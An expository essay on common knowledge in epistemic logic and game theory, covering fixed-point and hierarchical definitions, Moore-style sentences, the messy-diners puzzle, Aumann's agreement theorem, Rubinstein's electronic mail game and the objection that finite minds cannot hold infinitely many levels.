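The definition is circular, and the equation alone doesn't single out common knowledge. The empty set always solves it too, because nobody can know an impossibility. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, observe that the empty set is the least fixed point and common knowledge is the greatest. A greatest fixed point always exists because enlarging X never makes E(F ∩ X) smaller. The definition therefore picks out one event if we require the largest solution.

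For players who obey the axioms, the solutions of X = E(F ∩ X) are exactly the self-evident events inside F. If X is a solution, then whenever X holds, everyone knows both X and F, so F must hold. Conversely, if S is self-evident and lies inside F, then E(F ∩ S) = E(S) = S. The greatest fixed point is therefore the largest self-evident event inside F, which is C(F).

### Where the two definitions part

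Barwise argued that the fixed-point definition is more general. He proved that it implies every level of the hierarchy, and gave examples in which every level holds but the fixed-point condition does not. Later authors proved that the two definitions are equivalent. These results are consistent because the proof of equivalence depends on the conjunction axiom for infinitely many facts. If a player can know every level separately without knowing that they all hold, the definitions may not be equivalent.

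We can build such a case by adding a state to the harbour that continues without end to the left. In this state, the boat is on the open sea, beyond all the berths. Ann and Bob can then each establish that it is beyond any particular berth, but neither can establish that it is beyond all of them. So when the boat is at sea, they know an event only if it includes the open sea and every berth beyond some point.

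As before, each level of mutual knowledge that berth 5 is free removes one more berth from the right. A boat on the open sea is beyond all of these berths, so every finite level holds there. Ann and Bob also know each level, because each level includes the sea and every berth beyond some point. By the hierarchical definition, it is therefore common knowledge that berth 5 is free when the boat is at sea, but only then. Neither Ann nor Bob knows that the boat is at sea, so neither knows that they have common knowledge, and K_i(C(F)) = C(F) fails. The fixed-point definition requires the players to know that the condition holds, so by that definition they don't have common knowledge at sea.

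We might try to repair the hierarchy by adding what logicians call transfinite levels, which come after all the finite ones. The first is "everyone knows that all the finite levels hold", and more follow. In *Iterative and fixed point common belief* (1999), Heifetz showed that these levels aren't needed when the infinite version of the conjunction axiom holds, since the finite ones already match the fixed point. He also considered a weaker system in which players believe whatever follows from any one of their beliefs, but don't necessarily combine separate beliefs. Belief with a probability of at least 90% works like this, because two claims can each be 90% likely without being 90% likely to both be true. In this system, the fixed point implies every transfinite level, but no transfinite level implies the fixed point. *Common belief in monotonic epistemic logic* shows that the hierarchy and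 the fixed point agree in the models for such beliefs if we continue the levels far enough, though how far depends on the model.

*Access-based Intuitionistic Knowledge* (2020), which models knowledge without possible worlds, keeps two versions of common knowledge. The basic version is the infinite list, and the stronger one adds a principle of introspection. The paper accepts that this principle is evident when common knowledge arises after finitely many steps of communication, which leaves as doubtful the cases that take infinitely many. The choice of definition therefore matters little for an announcement in a classroom. But if we want to capture the players' awareness that a fact is in the open, the fixed-point definition is safer, because it guarantees this awareness without the infinite conjunction axiom.

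### Truths that can never be common knowledge

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is odd to assert "p, but I do not believe p". The sentence may be true, but the speaker can't know it. To know it, she would have to know p, and so believe it, and also know that she doesn't believe it. Yamada (2026), in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, studies a version for groups, "p, and it is not common knowledge that p."

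Let M be the event that F holds but is not common knowledge, M = F ∩ ¬C(F). Suppose M were common knowledge. Since M implies F, F would be common knowledge too. But M would also have to be true, so F would not be common knowledge. This is a contradiction, so C(M) is always empty. Therefore, whenever F is true but not common knowledge, M is also true and can't be common knowledge.

Unlike Moore's speaker, the players can know that a sentence of this kind is true. With Bob's better window, M = {3, 4}. If the boat is at berth 3, both players know that berth 5 is free and that this is not common knowledge. In the original harbour, F is never common knowledge, so M is the same event as F, and Ann and Bob have three levels of mutual knowledge of M when the boat is at berth 1. In the endless harbour they could have a million levels, but common knowledge of M is always impossible.

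The players can't have a false common belief in M either, provided their beliefs are consistent. For belief, M means that F holds and is not common belief. Since their beliefs are consistent, each player considers at least one state possible. If the players commonly believed M, then M would hold in that state and in every state reachable from it. F would therefore be common belief in that state, which would make M false there.

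In the harbour with the better window, a truthful announcement of M rules out every state except 3 and 4. Berth 5 is free in both, so it becomes common knowledge that berth 5 is free, and M becomes false. Yamada shows that an announcement leaves the players' situation unchanged exactly when they already commonly believe what it states. Since M can't be common belief, announcing it when it is true always changes their situation.

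Yamada (2026), in *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators*, proves that every sentence that can't be both true and common belief is equivalent to its own Moore version, "this holds, and it is not common belief that it holds". If we announce such a sentence repeatedly, removing the states where it is false each time, we eventually remove every state from any finite model. Yamada also constructs a sentence for which no fixed number of announcements is enough for every model.

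Joining two such sentences with "or" can produce one that the players can commonly know. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) gives the single-player version, in which a player with consistent, introspective beliefs can't believe "p, but I don't believe p", but can believe "either p is true and I don't believe it, or q is true and I don't believe it". For a version with common knowledge, suppose it is common knowledge between Ann and Bob that either the red lifeboat or the blue one has left the harbour, and that neither of them knows which. Then they also have common knowledge that one of the boats has left without its departure being common knowledge.

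## Why no finite number of levels was thought enough

People could have common knowledge far more easily if its definition stopped at a finite level, such as level 3. Philosophers and economists have given several arguments against stopping at any finite level. Most describe players who have many levels of mutual knowledge but still can't draw a conclusion, or safely make a choice, that common knowledge would allow.

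### The diners and the bell

Suppose this time some of the diners at the barbecue do have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see the others' faces but not her own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. If k diners are messy, nobody moves at the first k − 1 rings, and all k wipe their faces at the kth. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published an early version of this puzzle in 1953.

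Without the announcement, no diner would ever learn anything about her own face, however many times the cook rang. This is true even when two or more diners are messy, although everyone can then see a messy face and already knows what the announcement would tell them.

Suppose Cathy and Jennifer are messy and Mark is clean. Before the announcement, all three know that someone is messy, but Cathy doesn't know that Jennifer knows. Cathy can't see her own face, and if it were clean, Jennifer would see only clean faces. So level 1 holds but level 2 fails. After the announcement, Cathy knows that if her own face were clean, Jennifer would realise that she herself was messy and wipe her face at the first ring. Jennifer doesn't, so Cathy concludes that her own face is messy. Jennifer reasons the same way about Cathy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

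Now suppose Mark is messy too. Each diner sees two messy faces and knows that the others can each see at least one, so level 2 holds. Level 3 fails because Cathy doesn't know whether she is messy. If she were clean, Jennifer couldn't rule out that both of them were clean, and then Mark would see only clean faces. So Cathy doesn't know that Jennifer knows that Mark knows that someone is messy. Once the cook has spoken, Cathy can reason that if she were clean, Jennifer and Mark would be in the position of the two messy diners above and would wipe their faces at the second ring. They don't, so she knows she is messy, and all three wipe their faces at the third ring.

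With k messy diners, it takes k steps to get from the actual state to the state in which everyone is clean. Each step changes one diner's face from messy to clean, a difference that diner can't see. By the path rule from the harbour example, "someone is messy" is therefore mutual knowledge only up to level k − 1. The announcement makes it common knowledge, which adds level k and every level above it.

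*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) points out that this is more than the diners need, because level k would be enough. Suppose Cathy and Jennifer are dining alone and both are messy. The cook whispers to each that at least one of them is messy, and that he has told the other so. Each now knows that the other knows, which is level 2. Neither knows whether the other heard the second part of the message, so they don't reach level 3. But when Jennifer hasn't moved after the first ring, Cathy can still work out that her own face is messy.

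The puzzle shows that no single finite level is enough for every party. Whatever level we choose, a party with one more messy diner than that number will already have that level of knowledge and still need the next. The puzzle doesn't show that any particular party needs infinitely many levels. Fagin and colleagues make a similar point about real systems, which have only finitely many states. Some finite level is enough for these systems, as in any finite model, but it can be so high that the players couldn't count up to it, and for them it is "tantamount to infinity".

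### Secrets about secrets

The philosopher Dan Greco has used examples to argue that no finite level makes a fact public in the ordinary sense. In one example, discussed in Lederman's survey, a professor asks her students to write down the name of a US state without communicating. If they all write the same state, other than the one they are in, each wins $10. Before they start, she tells the class that she grew up in Maine, and Maine becomes the obvious answer.

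Now suppose she whispers this to each student instead, and adds that she is telling nobody else. Everyone knows where she grew up, but the fact isn't public, perhaps because level 2 is missing. So suppose she whispers to each student that she has told the whole class, but that each of the others thinks nobody else was told. The students now have level 2, and the fact still doesn't seem public. The professor can add another layer to the secret for each further level, apparently without ever making the fact public.

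Lederman gives two replies on behalf of those who would stop at a finite level. The first is that students who hear such a tangled whisper may not follow it, or may doubt that the others did. They would then lack level 4, and the example wouldn't count against the theory that four levels are enough. The second is that the fact may fail to seem public just because the whispers are so strange, however many levels they produce.

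He also suggests that the examples may prove too much. If students could read infinitely many messages in a finite time, each could learn from every new line on her screen that the others know of one more level, but don't know that she knows it. At the end the students would have every finite level, and so common knowledge by the traditional definition, but some people may still feel that the fact isn't public. If those people are right, the examples lack something that more levels can't supply.

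### Conventions that rest on false beliefs

Lewis argued that the nature of a convention requires an endless series of levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument with Schelling's couple in the department store, whom it calls Liz and Robert. Suppose both go to the second floor and find each other, but each went only because he or she thought the other would go there mindlessly. They have coordinated through false beliefs, and Lewis denied that this could be a convention, because people who follow a convention must be right about why the others follow it.

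If we correct these beliefs, the same problem can arise one level up. Liz now rightly believes that Robert will think about where to go, but wrongly believes that he takes her for an automaton. They still meet despite her mistake. However many levels we correct, there could be a false belief at the next. Lewis concluded that in a true convention it must be common knowledge that everyone prefers to conform if the others do.

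But Liz and Robert find each other in every version of the story, so the false beliefs don't stop them from coordinating. The argument is about which successes count as conventions, and someone who only wants to explain how people manage to meet can ignore it. It also leaves open the case of a person with no opinion at the tenth level, who has neither a true nor a false belief there. Lewis's notion of reason to believe covers this case, since it doesn't require her to form an opinion. Later writers have disputed whether conventions need common knowledge at all.

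Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, gives another argument, based on what people need to know before they act. Suppose neither Liz nor Robert wants to be on the second floor alone, so each will go only if they know that the other will. If Liz goes, she knows that Robert will go. Robert goes only if he knows that Liz will, so Liz knows that Robert knows that she will go. The same reasoning seems to continue without end.

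However, each step uses an easily overlooked premise. To get from "Robert will go" to "Robert knows that I will go", Liz must know that Robert follows the rule of never going unless he knows she will. At the next step, Robert must know that she knows this. The argument therefore yields unlimited levels of knowledge about the plan only if the players already have unlimited levels of knowledge about the rule. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) proves a version of this for belief. If two players have common belief that both follow the rule, they will act together only if they have common belief that they will. This no longer follows if their belief that both follow the rule reaches only some finite level, however high.

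### Agreeing to disagree

Common knowledge guarantees the conclusion of Aumann's theorem about disagreement, but no finite level does. Suppose Ann and Bob start from the same probabilities, and every combination of what they might learn has some chance of occurring. Each then gets private information and revises the probability of an event A. By the theorem, if it is common knowledge at some state that Ann's revised probability is q₁ and Bob's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

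The proof uses the meet, whose cells group together the states that are reachable from one another. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the actual state. Since Ann's number is common knowledge, it is q₁ in each of her cells inside M. In each of these cells, then, A takes up a share q₁ of the cell's original probability. M consists entirely of such cells, so adding them up gives

p(A ∩ M) = q₁ p(M).

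M also consists entirely of Bob's cells, so p(A ∩ M) = q₂ p(M) by the same reasoning. Therefore q₁ = q₂.

Aumann gave a small example to show that Ann and Bob can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. There are four equally likely states. Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and A is the event {1, 4}. If the actual state is 1, Ann gives A a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Ann knows Bob's probability, because it is 1/3 at both 1 and 2. Bob knows Ann's, because it is 1/2 at every state. These two probabilities are therefore level-1 mutual knowledge. But they are not level-2 mutual knowledge, because Bob can't rule out state 3, where Ann wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

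All four states are reachable from one another, so M contains all of them. Bob's number is 1/3 at three of the states and 1 at the other, and its average is 1/2, the same as Ann's. The proof fails because it requires his number to be the same throughout M.

This example has only one level, but a longer row of states gives more levels. Suppose there are eight states, with unequal probabilities. Ann's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, and Bob's are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8}.

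| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original probability, in thirtieths | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the state in A? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ann's revised probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bob's revised probability | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

At state 4, Ann's number is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. The nearest state where this isn't true is state 1, three steps away, so the disagreement is mutual knowledge to level 2. If we add two more states to the end of the row, each half as likely as the pair before, we get another level. So players can have any finite number of levels of mutual knowledge and still disagree, though they will seldom have many. In the eight-state row, the probability that the disagreement reaches level 1 is 40%, and the probability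 that it reaches level 2 is 20%.

The theorem has had a large influence on economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey used it to argue that purely speculative trade is impossible. But Aumann observed that people do disagree openly, including people who respect each other's judgement. He thought this might count against the assumption that people start with the same probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi had defended that assumption by arguing that people with the same information have no rational basis for different opinions. But Aumann didn't consider the evidence conclusive, since each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias in working out the probabilities.

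Sbardolini shows how a sceptic can turn the theorem against common knowledge. Imagine two ideally rational people who, as babies, had the same starting probabilities, have since learned different things, and now disagree. Suppose all of this is public between them. If everything public is common knowledge, then by the theorem they must agree, which is a contradiction. The sceptic concludes that a fact can be public without being common knowledge. We can resist this by denying that the two shared their starting probabilities, as many theorists of probability would anyway. So the theorem shows that common knowledge is stronger than every finite level, but it gives no example of something people actually do that requires more than a finite number of levels.

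### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) gives an example in which the difference affects what players should do. In the encyclopedia's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to eat together at whichever restaurant, A or B, has their favourite chef that day. He is at A with probability 0.51 and at B with probability 0.49. Restaurant B charges a heavy parking fee to anyone who turns up alone.

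| | Chef at A | Chef at B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go to A | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both go to B | 0 each | 2 each |
| They go to different restaurants | 0 for the one at A, −4 for the one at B | 0 for the one at A, −4 for the one at B |

Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If she can't tell Joanna, they do best by always going to A, which gives each of them 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 on average. If the chef's location were common knowledge, they could safely plan to follow him and get 2 every time. They still might not, because when he is at B neither wants to go there unless the other does.

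They arrange for Lizzi's computer to email Joanna's if and only if the chef is at B. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a small chance e of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

This situation has the same structure as the endless harbour. If we order the states by the total number of messages sent, Lizzi cannot tell some neighbouring pairs apart, and Joanna cannot tell apart the pairs in between. When one message has arrived, both know that the chef is at B. When two have arrived, both know that both know this. Each message that arrives adds one level, but Lizzi and Joanna never have common knowledge, because a finite chain of these pairs always leads back to the state in which the chef is at A.

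Rubinstein showed that they should always go to A, however many messages arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through the argument with the payoffs above, increasing the number of messages one at a time.

- **Lizzi has sent nothing.** The chef is at A, so she goes to A.
- **Joanna has sent nothing.** Either the chef is at A, or he is at B and Lizzi's message got lost. These have weights of 0.51 and 0.49e. If e is 1/10, the chance that he is at A is about 91%. Going to A is worth about 1.8 to Joanna, and going to B is worth −3.5 at best, so she goes to A.
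- **Lizzi has sent one message.** She knows that the chef is at B. Either her message got lost, or it arrived and Joanna's reply got lost. The first has a chance of e and the second a chance of (1 − e)e. The probability that her own message got lost is therefore e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e), which is more than 1/2. In that case Joanna has sent nothing and goes to A. If e is 1/10, going to B is worth at most −4 × 10/19 + 2 × 9/19, or about −1.2, while going to A is worth 0. So Lizzi goes to A.
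- **Joanna has sent one message.** Either it got lost, with probability 1/(2 − e), or Lizzi's next message did. If it got lost, Lizzi has sent only one message and goes to A. The numbers are the same as before, so Joanna goes to A.

The last calculation then applies to every later message. Going to B is worth the risk only if the other player is at least two-thirds likely to be there. But each player always thinks it more likely than not that her own last message got lost, and if it did, the other player will be at A. More reliable equipment doesn't help, because although the exchange tends to last longer as e approaches zero, the probability 1/(2 − e) that a player's last message got lost when the exchange stops approaches 1/2, not zero.

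The first step assumes that Lizzi goes to A when she knows that the chef is there. But if she is certain that Joanna will go to B, she gets 0 wherever she goes. So the two could also settle on always going to B, and neither would gain by changing. In Lederman's version, any trip to B brings a loss when the chef is at A, so Lizzi goes to A whatever she expects Joanna to do.

The result also depends on how bad it is to be alone at B. If the fee were 1 instead of 4, a player would need only a one-third chance of company. Lizzi would have that after sending one message, if e were less than 1/2. Each player could then plan to go to B whenever he or she had sent at least one message. They would meet there if her first message arrived, so one level of mutual knowledge would be enough.

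With the original payoffs, no finite number of levels changes what Lizzi and Joanna should do. Sbardolini calls this a discontinuity at infinity. In this respect the game differs from the frictionless plane, to which some philosophers compare common knowledge. As we reduce the friction on a real surface, an object slides further and further, so we can use the ideal case to predict roughly what will happen. But Lizzi and Joanna come no closer to choosing B as they gain more levels, so in this game a high finite level is a poor approximation to common knowledge.

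### Replies to the mail game

Rubinstein found his result counterintuitive. If seventeen messages had gone through, we would expect both players to go to B. People who play similar games in the laboratory often make the equivalent choice after only a few messages. Rubinstein thought the result seems paradoxical because mathematical induction isn't part of everyday reasoning.

Some economists have asked whether Rubinstein's conclusion depends on the automatic replies. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson let the players decide whether to send messages, or made messages costly to send or read, and found equilibria in which both players choose B after finitely many messages. But *Faulty Communication* shows that the conclusion survives more realistic timing and some versions with more than two players, and argues that it may survive when players choose whether to communicate. So the conclusion isn't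 limited to Rubinstein's set-up, though it does depend on how the messages work.

Lederman's objection concerns what the players believe about each other. Joanna goes to A when she has sent nothing because she is certain that Lizzi is rational, meaning that Lizzi chooses whatever gives her the best expected payoff. For Lizzi to predict this after sending one message, she must be certain that Joanna is certain that Lizzi is rational. Each further step in the argument requires one more level of certainty. To show that Lizzi should still go to A after sending seventeen messages, we need 34 levels of certainty about rationality. To prove the result for any number of messages, we need every level.

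Lederman shows that without this assumption, Joanna can rationally go to B after sending one message. In his model, e is 1/10 and Joanna thinks it 60% likely that Lizzi is a reckless type who will go to B after sending one message, although this is a bad bet. Otherwise, she thinks, Lizzi will go to B after sending two. When Joanna has sent one message, these possibilities together give a probability of 15/19, or about 79%, that Lizzi will be at B, which is above the two-thirds Joanna needs.

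Players who face no reckless type can now do the same. A rational Lizzi who thinks that she is probably dealing with the Joanna just described can go to B after sending two messages. So can a different Joanna, who is certain that she is dealing with this Lizzi. This Lizzi and the second Joanna are both rational, and each is certain that the other is. But Lizzi isn't certain that Joanna is certain that Lizzi is rational, and this doubt is enough to let them meet at B. Lederman adds further types to get the same outcome with any finite number of levels of certainty about rationality.

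Lederman accepts that Rubinstein's result holds if rationality is common knowledge. But since people do sensibly choose B, he concludes that they don't have common knowledge of each other's rationality, which he regards as a technical assumption that makes models easier to solve. This seems to be the strongest reply, because it explains why the induction is valid and why following it would still be a mistake. The game shows only that finitely many levels of knowledge about where the chef is have no effect when people have infinitely many levels of knowledge about each other's rationality. Those finite levels could still matter between people who have only finitely many levels of both.

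### Games that need only a few levels

In other games, a finite number of levels is clearly enough. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but the farmer whose corn ripens first would have no reason to return the favour once his own corn was in. The second farmer foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose part of their crop. The second farmer is using backward induction, which means working out what will happen at the end of a game and reasoning back to the beginning. He only needs to know that the first farmer is rational and knows how the game works, which is far less than common knowledge.

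A longer game needs more levels. In the encyclopedia's example, Alan and Fiona take turns to continue or stop, with at most four moves. If both always continue, each gets 3. If Alan stops at once, each gets 1. Fiona does better by stopping at the fourth move, and at each earlier move the player does better by stopping than by letting the other stop at the next one. So Alan should stop at the third move, Fiona at the second, and Alan at the first. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri showed what each player has to know for this reasoning to work.

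| Move | Player | What she or he needs, besides being rational and knowing the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Fiona | nothing more |
| 3 | Alan | knows that Fiona is rational and that she knows the game |
| 2 | Fiona | knows that Alan is rational and has the knowledge listed for move 3 |
| 1 | Alan | knows that Fiona has the knowledge listed for move 2 |

Written out in full, the last row is "Alan knows that Fiona knows that Alan knows that Fiona is rational." That is three levels, one fewer than the number of moves. As with the diners, no fixed number of levels is enough for games of every length, but each game needs only finitely many.

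Bicchieri also argued that players can have too many levels of knowledge. Suppose Alan unexpectedly continues at his first move. If Fiona has only the knowledge in the table, she can explain this by supposing that Alan lacked some of his. Perhaps he didn't know that she knew that he knew she was rational. She can still expect him to stop at the third move, so she stops at the second. But if the game and everyone's rationality are common knowledge, she can't explain his move this way, because it contradicts what she knows. She has no clear basis for predicting his next move, and may have no good reason to stop.

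If this is right, adding levels can undermine a prediction that fewer levels support. Many game theorists, including Aumann, defend the usual view that common knowledge of rationality leads players to stop at once. They can reply that Alan's move is fixed once he has made it, so Fiona need consider only the rest of the game. Bicchieri and other critics answer that she must also ask why he made it, because her expectations about his next move depend on his reason.

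## Whether a finite mind can meet an infinite list of conditions

If no finite number of levels is enough, people need infinitely many, and a human mind may not have room for them. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark, Marshall's co-author, wrote in 1996 that common belief can't describe anyone's state of mind, because it "requires an infinitely large mental capacity". His objection has three premises:

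1. A player who has common knowledge of a fact knows infinitely many things.
2. Each thing she knows takes up some of her mental capacity.
3. Her mental capacity is finite.

If all three premises are true, nobody has ever had common knowledge of anything. The premise that people have finite minds is hard to deny, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the other two.

### Knowing infinitely many things at once

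Lederman denies that each piece of knowledge needs its own space in the mind. He knows that there isn't exactly one unicorn, that there aren't exactly two, and so on for every number. He has never thought about most of these infinitely many facts, but he knows them all because he knows that there are no unicorns. Any theory of knowledge has to allow for this, whatever it implies about common knowledge. Lederman thinks that people probably never have common knowledge, but for other reasons.

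Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected that speakers would need to carry out "an infinite series of checks" to establish common knowledge. Thomason (2021) gives a similar answer to this objection in *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*. We know from a single proof that for every number there is a larger prime, even though it is very hard to show that a particular large number is prime. Likewise, the difficulty of thinking about a particular high level doesn't show that we can't know something about every level.

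These examples refute the premise about capacity. But in each, we already know one general fact that covers all the particular ones, and neither shows what that general fact would be for common knowledge. "It is common knowledge that F" would suffice, since it implies every level, but the objection is that nobody could come to know this.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Lederman discusses in his doctoral thesis, proposes that we describe a person's beliefs by the possibilities she has ruled out, rather than as a list of sentences stored in her mind. In the harbour where Bob has the better window, level 1 of mutual knowledge that berth 5 is free is the event {1, 2, 3}, and every higher level is the event {1, 2}. If the boat is at berth 1, Ann has ruled out berths 3, 4 and 5, so she knows that the boat is at 1 or 2, which is the same as knowing every level. On this view, the infinitely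 many levels are different ways to describe the few things she knows about berth 5.

Stalnaker also thinks common belief is easier for the mind than belief up to a high finite level. In his view, to believe something up to six levels but not seven, a person would have to represent a possibility that differs from the others only at the seventh level. Lederman replies that people leave possibilities open without representing them. For all he knows, the number of stars could be any number above 100 trillion, and he has never considered most of these possibilities. A person may likewise be able to leave the seventh level open without representing it. This reply removes Stalnaker's reason for thinking common belief is simpler, but it doesn't show that common belief is beyond a finite mind.

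### Common knowledge of every logical truth

If we identify facts with sets of states, players know more than any real person does. A truth of logic holds in every state, so everyone knows it in every state, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Every logical truth is therefore common knowledge in every group. Arithmetic doesn't vary between states either, so for any thousand-digit number, Ann and Bob have common knowledge of whether it is prime. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience.

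Lederman points out that the same mechanism affects the axioms of knowledge. Theorists usually impose an axiom such as positive introspection by making it true in every state, which makes it common knowledge that everyone satisfies it. He built models in which the assumptions need to hold only in the state that represents the actual world. In some of them, all the assumptions that Aumann stated informally for his theorem about disagreement are true, and the players still agree to disagree. The theorem therefore also depends on the players having common knowledge of some of these assumptions, which the standard model includes implicitly.

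The standard model can't settle whether a finite mind can have common knowledge, because its players have common knowledge of infinitely many things before they have looked at anything. It is no surprise that they can also have common knowledge about a boat. Thomason defends common attitudes as an idealisation, like others that logicians and economists find useful. This is a good reason to keep using the model, but calling it an idealisation means accepting that it doesn't describe anyone's actual mind.

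### Lewis's finite basis

Lewis's analysis doesn't depend on players like these. He looked for something in the players' situation from which all the levels would follow, and called it a basis for common knowledge. At the barbecue, the basis is the state of affairs A, in which the cook announces to the assembled diners that at least one of them is messy. Let F be the fact that at least one of them is messy. A is a basis for common knowledge of F if A holds and meets three conditions:

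1. Every diner has reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to every diner that every diner has reason to believe that A holds.
3. A indicates to every diner that F.

Under Lewis's definition, A indicates F to Cathy if, supposing she had reason to believe that A held, she would "thereby" have reason to believe F. Without the word "thereby", A would indicate to Cathy everything she already has reason to believe, including things unrelated to the announcement, such as that she has just eaten spareribs.

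What the announcement indicates to someone depends on her background information and on how she draws conclusions from evidence. A diner who thinks the cook is always joking will not infer that anyone is messy. Lewis therefore added the assumption that the players have reason to believe they share background information and standards of inference, closely enough for the announcement to indicate the same things to all of them. He used this assumption to get from each level to the next, but he never proved that the step follows from his definitions, as Vromen (2023) points out in *Reasoning with reasons*.

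Cubitt and Sugden closed this gap in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*. In their reconstruction, a player has reason to believe whatever she can derive in the logic she accepts as a standard of reasoning. If this logic lets her infer a fact from A, then A indicates that fact to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five axioms that indication should obey. Under three of them, A indicates whatever it entails, if A indicates two facts it also indicates that both hold, and if A indicates B and B indicates a fact, then A indicates that fact. The derivation of the levels uses only the other two, which we can call detachment and attribution.

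- **Detachment.** If Cathy has reason to believe A, and A indicates x to her, then she has reason to believe x.
- **Attribution.** If A indicates to Cathy that Jennifer has reason to believe A, and Cathy has reason to believe that A indicates x to Jennifer, then A indicates to Cathy that Jennifer has reason to believe x.

The derivation also needs a precise form of Lewis's assumption of shared standards, which is that if A indicates x to one diner, she has reason to believe it indicates x to each of the others.

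The table shows the derivation of one chain at each of the first three levels. It follows the line-by-line version of Cubitt and Sugden's proof in Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), *Proof of Proposition 2.11*. R_C(F) means that Cathy has reason to believe F, and R_J(F) and R_M(F) mean the same for Jennifer and Mark.

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | R_C(A) | condition 1 |
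| 2 | A indicates R_J(A) to Cathy | condition 2 |
| 3 | A indicates F to Cathy | condition 3 |
| 4 | R_C(F), which is level 1 | lines 1 and 3, detachment |
| 5 | R_C(A indicates F to Jennifer) | line 3, shared standards |
| 6 | A indicates R_J(F) to Cathy | lines 2 and 5, attribution |
| 7 | R_C(R_J(F)), which is level 2 | lines 1 and 6, detachment |
| 8 | A indicates R_M(F) to Cathy | the same argument as for line 6, with Mark in place of Jennifer |
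| 9 | R_C(A indicates R_M(F) to Jennifer) | line 8, shared standards |
| 10 | A indicates R_J(R_M(F)) to Cathy | lines 2 and 9, attribution |
| 11 | R_C(R_J(R_M(F))), which is level 3 | lines 1 and 10, detachment |

The last line corresponds to the chain that was missing when all three diners were messy and the cook had not yet spoken. The same argument works for any other names, and each further level repeats the three steps of shared standards, attribution and detachment.

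Nobody at the table has to go through these steps. Lewis described the levels as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". His answer to Clark is therefore that the infinite list consists of conclusions the diners' evidence supports, not of their mental states. Evidence can support infinitely many conclusions without the diners having to think of them.

### Whether the basis is really finite

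Thomason thinks the comparison with prime numbers leaves a harder version of the objection unanswered, because there may be no single proof that covers every level. Suppose Ann says to Bob, "I'll be at home this afternoon." To know that he knows this, she has to assume that he heard and understood her. For Bob to know that she knows he knows, he has to assume that she knows he heard and understood. Each level can depend on new evidence, so the conditions could be true up to some level and false at the next.

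In Cubitt and Sugden's derivation, this risk lies in the assumption of shared standards. Line 5 applies this assumption to the fact that someone is messy, line 9 to Mark's reason to believe this, and each later level to a longer statement. The assumption is one general rule with infinitely many instances, some of which could be true while others are false. For example, Cathy may have reason to believe that Jennifer would infer from the announcement that someone is messy. But if Jennifer may have thought that Mark wasn't listening, Cathy may have no reason to believe that Jennifer would infer anything about what Mark has reason to believe. The second level would then hold, but the third could fail.

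In *Inferring Lewisian Common Knowledge Using Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Cranefield, Srivathsan and Pitt (2024) found a finite test for this assumption. They wrote a program that works out what "any fool" would perceive and believe in a given place, such as a square with a public monument. To check the assumption directly, the program would need a model of what any fool believes, another of what any fool believes that any fool believes, and so on without end. They proved that if the first two models have the same structure, the assumption holds at every level. The program therefore needs only two models to infer that the information on the monument is common knowledge.

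This directly answers the claim that the series needs infinite capacity, since a program with two nested models has very little capacity. It works because the program applies the same rules to everyone. If the people in the square reason differently from one another, the program can pass the test and still be wrong about them.

Thomason's own solution is to let players assume that nothing unusual is happening. His rule is that if Ann supposes something, and nothing is abnormal, then she supposes that Bob supposes it too. She can assume that nothing is abnormal unless she has some reason to think otherwise, such as a puzzled look on Bob's face. Applying the rule repeatedly gives every level, so if nothing is abnormal, she supposes that the fact is commonly supposed. Thomason considers this as good as actual common knowledge and easier to attain. It may be as good for deciding what to do, but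 Ann could suppose all this when Bob has misheard her and still looks attentive, so her supposition doesn't guarantee that the two of them have anything in common.

He adds that Lewis's approach suits people who are looking at or listening to the same thing, but explains little about other sources of common ground. Two strangers who find out that they both grew up in Chicago and love opera can take for granted many things that neither has seen the other learn. Thomason suggests that people remember where they learned things, and can therefore pick out what a fellow Chicagoan and opera fan would also know.

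### Reasons treated as objects

Vromen objects that Cubitt and Sugden's players can't have conflicting reasons. For example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to believe that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to believe that he wasn't. Someone can have both reasons at once, but Cubitt and Sugden assume that the logic each player accepts is consistent, so it can't support both conclusions. Their players also accept every valid rule of inference, so they have reason to believe every logical truth. This is still a form of logical omniscience, but a milder one, because having a reason to believe a theorem isn't the same as believing it.

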